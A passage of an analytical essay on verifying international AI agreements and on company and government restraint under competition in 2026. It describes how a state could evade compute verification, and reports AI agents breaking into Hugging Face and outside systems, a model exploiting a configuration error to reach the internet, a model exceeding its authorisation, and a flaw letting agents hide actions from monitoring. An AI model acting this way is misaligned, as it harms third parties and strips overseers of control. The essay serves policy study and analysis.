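A cheat needs only one weak point. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations of the first three kinds but only 30 per cent of hidden clusters, a sensible cheat will hide a cluster, so the real detection rate is about 30 per cent. That is almost enough to deter cheating in the earlier example where being first brought a modest advantage, but far too low in the one where it brought a decisive lead.

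Governments could use several methods, which differ a good deal in how ready they are.

| Method | Main use | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Finding hidden clusters | In use for other purposes, but weak against small or disguised sites |
| Chip registry with spot checks | Finding missing chips | Sellers have records, but an international registry is only a proposal |
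| Inspectors on site | Checking known clusters and laboratories | Long nuclear precedent, but no comparable AI agreement |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Testing an owner's account of it | Researchers have designed tests, which a cheat may be able to fool |
| Power meters and network taps | Finding undeclared work in known clusters | Designed, with major technical problems unsolved |
| Security features inside chips | Recording what a chip has run | On sale and tried in pilots, but probably breakable by a great power |
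| Whistle-blowers, interviews and spying | All four questions | Available now, with unknown reliability |

### Finding the clusters and counting the chips

The biggest clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One H100 chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and the cooling. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs some 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, along with substations and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. A cluster of 1,000 needs 1.4 megawatts and would fit inside an ordinary warehouse. At the chip speed MIRI assumes in its draft treaty, 1,000 chips would exceed the treaty's limit on training compute in less than 12 days. Satellites can therefore help enforce a limit close to the scale of today's largest training runs, but they are much less useful for enforcing one as low as MIRI's.

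Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, since a determined state could put a data centre underground, underwater or in a disguised building. They add that hiding one creates other risks. For instance, few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, and their employees might talk.

Counting chips gives inspectors another way to find a hidden cluster. Very few factories can make the best chips, so a registry could track each chip from the factory to its destruction. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the registry and ask to see them. If 1 per cent were missing, a random check of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Smaller diversions would require larger samples. If 1,000 chips had vanished from a stock of 4 million, inspectors would have to check about 12,000 to have the same chance of noticing.

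That stock is a realistic size. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Many left the factory before anyone proposed a registry, so inspectors would have to trace them afterwards. As at the plutonium plant, a small percentage of a very large stock is still a lot. Harack and colleagues also warn that an account of known chips can mislead if a state is making others in secret, although the engineers and machines it uses for known production are unavailable for secret production.

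Chips could also enforce the rules themselves. In one design, a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a coded licence, so a stolen cluster would soon be useless. Whoever issues the licences could also disable another country's computers, and the designers have suggested that several parties should have to approve this.

### Checking what the chips have done

A company that declares it trained a model on particular data could save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would then choose a random stretch between two copies, repeat that part of the training on computers they trust, and check whether they get roughly the same result. A company might still invent records of training that never happened, and researchers are working on further tests to detect such forgeries.

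Repeating a declared run does not show whether the cluster also did something else. To check that, inspectors could compare the cluster's total power use with what the declared work should have needed. If they can do this to within 2 per cent, the owner of 100,000 chips can still hide the work of 2,000. Network taps, which record samples of the data passing between chips, might reduce the amount that can be hidden. The strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might take one device per chip, which means millions of devices.

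The most ambitious schemes try to escape Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. As a cluster works, its hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that identify a piece of data without revealing it. The owner would later bring the data to a neutral data centre that the two governments had built and guarded together. Computers there would use the codes to confirm that the data was the original, test it against the rules and release only the result. The inspecting side could also keep its tests secret, so the owner could not prepare for them.

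Some of the technology for detecting cheating already works. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden even while a program is using it. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but that nobody should count on it against a serious attempt by the United States or China. There is evidence for his caution. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such technologies from Intel and AMD in 2024, and that a graduate student with a laptop had broken a certified Intel security module four years earlier.

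Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that developers would learn to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. The forecast still depends on that effort being made, and on solving problems whose solutions have so far only been outlined.

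### Inspectors and insiders

Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could rely on human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", an idea it credits to Dan Hendrycks. China and the United States would each place inspectors inside the other's AI companies. The inspectors could question employees and read internal messages, code and records of what the computers had run, but not change anything. According to the essay, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring system is in place.

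This is a considerable change from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.), which rejected a moratorium partly because no government could check on the others. Human inspectors could also enforce rules that can't be checked with a power meter, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research unsupervised.

The proposal deals with the transparency trade-off by giving up most secrets. AI Frontiers argues that the companies would lose little, since employees move between them constantly and foreign spies can already steal what they want. That is plausible for commercial secrets, but a government would not let a rival's inspectors read its intelligence services' work. If some of that work runs in the buildings to be inspected, the government will want to keep the inspectors out. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore advises developers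 to build AI data centres well away from sensitive military sites.

Inspecting whole labs also doesn't reveal hidden ones. At Tuwaitha, inspectors saw everything they came to see while the forbidden work went on next door. AI Frontiers proposes finding hidden projects by auditing chipmakers, so its plan depends as much on an accurate count of chips as on good inspectors.

Whistle-blowers might expose projects that inspectors never visit. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding anyone at Microsoft, and 1,254 to an early version of Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94 per cent. With 20 carefully chosen people, it would be 18 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and people who work together and fear the same police do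 not decide independently whether to report. Thousands worked on Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, yet foreign governments learned little about its size. AI may also weaken this method, because a project whose engineers are mostly AI systems has fewer people who could report it.

MIRI's draft treaty would protect whistle-blowers and let inspectors visit suspect sites at short notice. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but note that a government may see this as bribing its citizens to defect. They expect the United States and China to keep relying on their own intelligence whatever inspectors report. This would be normal, since national intelligence agencies have often alerted the IAEA to violations.

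Baker had earlier studied the nuclear record for lessons about AI. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of attack, and escorted each other's inspectors everywhere. Baker concluded that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification had been, provided governments prepared for it. They would need secure ways to check the hardware and a partial inspection system they could expand quickly once they had the will.

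### The garage

McGinnis's claim that AI research "can be done in a garage" is now wrong for the most advanced systems. They need chip clusters on the scale of 140 megawatts, which are far too large for a garage, and building one involves a handful of suppliers and many people who might reveal it.

The claim that AI could be trained in a garage is much less wrong about systems that were recently the most advanced. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years and 15 in eight, few enough to fit there. Estimates of the rate vary so widely that the drop to 15 chips could take less than four years or more than 20, and better chips would shorten that time. Baker and colleagues doubt that any verification system could keep a fixed ability out of reach forever. They think verification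 should track the most advanced systems, so that governments understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

Published weights make a secret project easier because it can take an open-weight model and train it further, which needs far fewer chips than the original training. Inspectors cannot prevent this by having the weights deleted, since Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult for anyone to prove that they have kept no copy.

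Distributed training mainly makes cheating harder to detect by satellite. A developer could divide 100,000 chips among 100 warehouses, none of which would look unusual in a satellite photograph. It would still have to obtain 100,000 chips and employ people at every site, so a chip registry and whistle-blowers might catch it. As training spreads across more sites, an agreement depends more on an accurate count of the chips.

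McGinnis expected many routes to advanced AI, and one of them might need so little computing power that none of the hardware checks would detect it. Daley mentions a milder case that already exists. A "reasoning" model can gain abilities by working longer on each problem, with no new training run for inspectors to detect.

So the fourth premise fails, at least for now, for a race to build the largest systems, but holds fairly well for a ban on all smaller ones. This weakens McGinnis's argument, which most needs the premise to hold for the largest systems. A poor and isolated hold-out state could probably run or adapt an old model in secret, but it could not secretly overtake the leaders unless someone found a much cheaper method.

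### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would tolerate, and, as Daley points out, no seismologist had calculated either one. That year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

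Daley applies this history to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and an undeclared run above that amount would be a violation. Both could still build whatever they liked. Because the rule would only give each side warning of what the other was doing, it would be a much smaller concession than a cap.

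Even so, he thinks that solving one verification problem could make another worse. The inspected state worries about espionage, so it restricts the data it hands over. That leaves doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents of the agreement at home use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of espionage. AI could speed up this cycle, because the analysis that finds a hidden training run can also reveal, from routine reports, how fast a laboratory is progressing or how reliable a country's computers are. A state also has to consider what its rival's future systems might extract from data it hands over today.

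Opponents of an agreement can exploit real doubts about verification. During the test-ban debates, scientists knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Critics assumed this would be easy and called the ban unverifiable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Opponents of AI agreements could use Dodge and Hochberg's objections in the same way, whatever their technical merits.

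The AI Frontiers essay appeared two weeks before Daley's article, but it suggests a reply to it. If both governments accepted that most commercial secrets will leak anyway, they would have less reason to restrict access, and the cycle might never start. Harack's neutral data centre would address the same step with technology. Daley wants a similar system, one that lets the inspected state check exactly what information has left its control, but he considers it conjecture whether this could withstand a hostile government.

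The cycle is not inevitable. Better satellites made arms control easier in the 1970s because each superpower could gather evidence without needing access to the other's sites. Improved monitoring is more likely to cause trouble when it needs the inspected state's consent, as nearly every method of looking inside a data centre does.

Daley's rule also works only if both governments want warning, and a leading government that expected a decisive advantage would prefer to keep its rival uninformed. AI Frontiers argues that only willingness is missing, and cites the inspectors who counted warheads at American and Soviet bases. Uppsala University (2026), however, attributes the success of that period to mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, and notes that states made no new verified agreements of this kind in the 2000s. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman is slightly more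 hopeful, finding that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible.

Governments could test the methods before such a moment comes. An international group of seismologists spent two decades developing the checks that diplomats later wrote into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Daley would like a similar group for AI that works much faster. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures. Even the five years that Harack and colleagues allow would be a long time if algorithms keep improving at their present rate.

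## Have AI developers and governments held back under competition?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most valuable work while competitors were still releasing new models. If Vinge was right that competition defeats restraint, it should have done so in 2025 and 2026, when leading AI companies overtook each other every few weeks and the American and Chinese governments each wanted their own country to lead. Both companies' written promises did, however, leave them room to respond to less careful rivals.

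### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for handling dangerous models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm significantly easier, and one with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, and while developing a Critical one.

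The framework also covers what happens if a rival builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's own precautions would then do less to reduce the total danger, so the company "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It would first have to confirm rigorously what the rival had done. It would also have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

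Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it. The conditions require OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than its rival, but they still let the least careful developer determine how strong those safeguards must be. The condition about overall risk is also easiest to meet when risk is already high, because another poorly guarded model adds little once a rival has released one.

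### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's rules once went further, because they could require it to stop training stronger models. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of dangerous ability with a set of safeguards. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required a temporary pause if the models' growth outran Anthropic's "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

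Anthropic's pledge always had an exception that depended on what rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describes how that exception grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

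In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the language that implied a pause. Explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and doubted that one company could provide the safeguards more capable models would need. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

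The rewritten policy is more direct about competition. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is McGinnis's first premise, applied to companies instead of states. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

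Anthropic's plans fall well short of its recommendations for AI that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress. It recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that the system would not help a hostile government, or even the developer's own chief executive, cause a catastrophe, and that it is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, full records of its critical AI development, systematic tests of its Claude models and published reports. It could do all of this and still run a system that it could not show to be safe.

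The timing of the rewrite supports Vinge. Anthropic dropped the pledge because it expected competition to make keeping it too great a disadvantage, but conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful developers pulled ahead, "has not yet arisen". Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had reported that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old thresholds, for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk from models with the wrong goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, but Williams and Freund note that the new policy no longer commits it to give that explanation in full.

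Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy change at first but came to think it defensible. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and a company that must stop at a threshold has a reason not to admit reaching it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, adds that the company could always revise its policy, although outsiders easily got the impression that it could not. This defence gives Vinge's argument considerable support, because the pledge was never much of a restraint if insiders never expected it to survive competition.

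Less burdensome precautions have held up better under competition. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards on its own, mainly to keep its AI from helping with chemical and biological weapons. By its own account the cost was reasonable, and the rewrite left those safeguards in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so. Vinge expected competition to defeat even milder safety rules, so these cases are evidence against his prediction.

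OpenAI and Anthropic now act differently when they are unsure how careful their rivals are. OpenAI starts with strict safeguards and may relax them after confirming that a rival is less careful. Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and, as Williams and Freund explain, will strengthen them only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Neither company can see much of the other's internal work, so each will often keep the safeguards it started with. Anthropic's rewrite is therefore a bigger retreat than OpenAI's clause allowing it to relax its safeguards.

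Both companies describe themselves as players in an assurance game, meaning they would hold back if they could trust the others to do the same. A company gives up nothing by claiming this. But if the claim is true, better information about rivals could change what the companies do, which would not happen in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems". It paused some development that summer, as did OpenAI, which had more problems to fix and paused more of its work.

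In July OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, and by early August it had signs that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its response. Right after the break-in, it stopped using frontier models for research that involved running code or using tools with internet access, and then decided case by case what could resume. Later, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also put off its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller-scale training continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later reported that it had restarted the large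 run on 28 August, and it began releasing Astra on 3 September.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. On 31 August it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and internal use of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, work resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,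 which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It now requires automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run them. A developer that skipped the monitoring could do the same work more cheaply, so this ongoing expense is better evidence of restraint under competition than a two-week pause, provided OpenAI keeps the monitoring in place.

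OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, both during OpenAI's 11-day pause. The two companies must have trained these models well before the pause began, so the launches do not show that either exploited it. OpenAI did not visibly fall behind, since Astra still shared first place on Epoch AI's index in late October. Its two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half the time a leading model typically stays ahead. Any ground it lost might show only in models it releases months later.

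Both companies stopped because of their own failures. A company whose software breaks into other businesses faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, and would have to fix the problem in any industry. An airline will ground aircraft with a cracked part even while its competitors are flying, but it still competes with them for passengers. Relinquishment is much more demanding because a company would have to stop while its systems were working well and its rivals were catching up. None of these pauses happened under those conditions.

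OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety evaluator, Redwood Research, had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year. The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

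OpenAI did not expect others to wait either. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes an urgent need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". Vinge would have agreed that somebody else would get there.

The pauses are still some evidence against Vinge's argument. Anthropic stopped some of its training months after removing the pledge that might have required it to. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if rivals were careless, but in August it tightened them. Both companies showed more restraint than their policies suggested. They acted when they saw evidence of danger in their own models, which fits MIRI's hope that a near miss could create the will to stop. So far, though, the near misses have delayed training by only a few weeks.

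The shelved release is a somewhat stronger case of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product launch over its own test results while Anthropic and Google were launching new models. But few customers want an agent that exceeds its authority, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to shelve the release as well as a safety one.

### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Both said they wanted a slower race, but neither promised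 to slow down alone.

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's recommendations both depend on what rivals are doing, but each company currently knows little about that beyond what the others publish. Evaluators working inside every leading company could tell each of them whether the others were keeping their promises. These evaluators would need the power to check repairs as well as find faults. METR and Redwood had not checked repairs at OpenAI.

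A joint slowdown would also suit the leading companies. If every developer slowed by the same amount, the leaders would stay ahead and keep their customers while newcomers waited. The Baruch Plan would have favoured the United States in a similar way. Amodei and Altman may still be sincere, since someone can fear a technology and also profit from a slowdown. A fixed ceiling on capability would test their sincerity more than a limit on speed, because it would let competitors catch up.

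On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so several rivals made the same promises at once. No Chinese company signed it. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures concern how a company supervises its own work, and a company could adopt all of them without slowing down. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding.

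Williams and Freund had already argued that if being careful alone would put Anthropic at too great a disadvantage, then by its own logic it should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, had written that sufficient regulation did not look likely. The accord came seven months later and still left each company free to withdraw.

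### Promises between Washington and Beijing

Trump has refused to slow AI down by law or treaty. Around the time of his September summit with Xi, where the two leaders discussed AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". SI stands for "superintelligence", his preferred name for AI in general.

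This supports Vinge less than it seems to, because he predicted that governments would press on even if they were terrified of the result. In the same speech, quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and said that its bad elements needed careful management. A president who thinks the danger is small and the potential gain is large would race even if Vinge was wrong about frightened governments.

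Xi Jinping has called for international cooperation on AI and offered to help developing countries, partly through open-source models. He said in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". This position also suits China's interests, since it is behind and would benefit from shared technology and from rules that slowed the leader. Two of the leading AI companies wanted a joint slowdown, but the government of the leading country rejects one.

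The U.S. and Chinese governments did agree to talk. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September announcements. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the State Council said it would take place in November.

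On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. The two leaders met there for an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. It is unclear whether their discussion counts as the promised exchange, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session between officials.

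The meeting did produce one promise of restraint. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the wording that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

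As Bessent described it, the agreement is broader than one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had much reason to hand that decision to a machine. Keeping the new promise could be a greater sacrifice for both armies, because in ordinary combat an army that waits for a human decision may lose to one that does not. But the published accounts don't define a major military action or include a way to check compliance, and an army could satisfy the wording by having an officer approve whatever the machine recommended.

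### Chips for China

The United States has tried harder to hold back China than itself, though not consistently. In 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then permitted them. That December, it announced that it would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue.

Less than a year later it tightened the controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures.

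Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits before the trip, and told reporters that nobody would want to insult China just before arriving there. He also suggested Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips, a later generation than the H200, to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. After the meeting, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips.

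A government that sells its rival older chips but withholds the newest is trying to keep a lead and earn money from it. That is compatible with Vinge's view of competition. It also weakens Dodge and Hochberg's case for denying China chips instead of negotiating, because governments can be tempted to break a policy of denial by selling chips, much as they can be tempted to cheat on a treaty.

The controls also make any later agreement harder to reach. The United States is already trying to slow Chinese AI so that it can stay ahead. If it proposed that both countries slow down for safety, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that it still wanted to stay ahead, unless the terms also limited what American companies could build.
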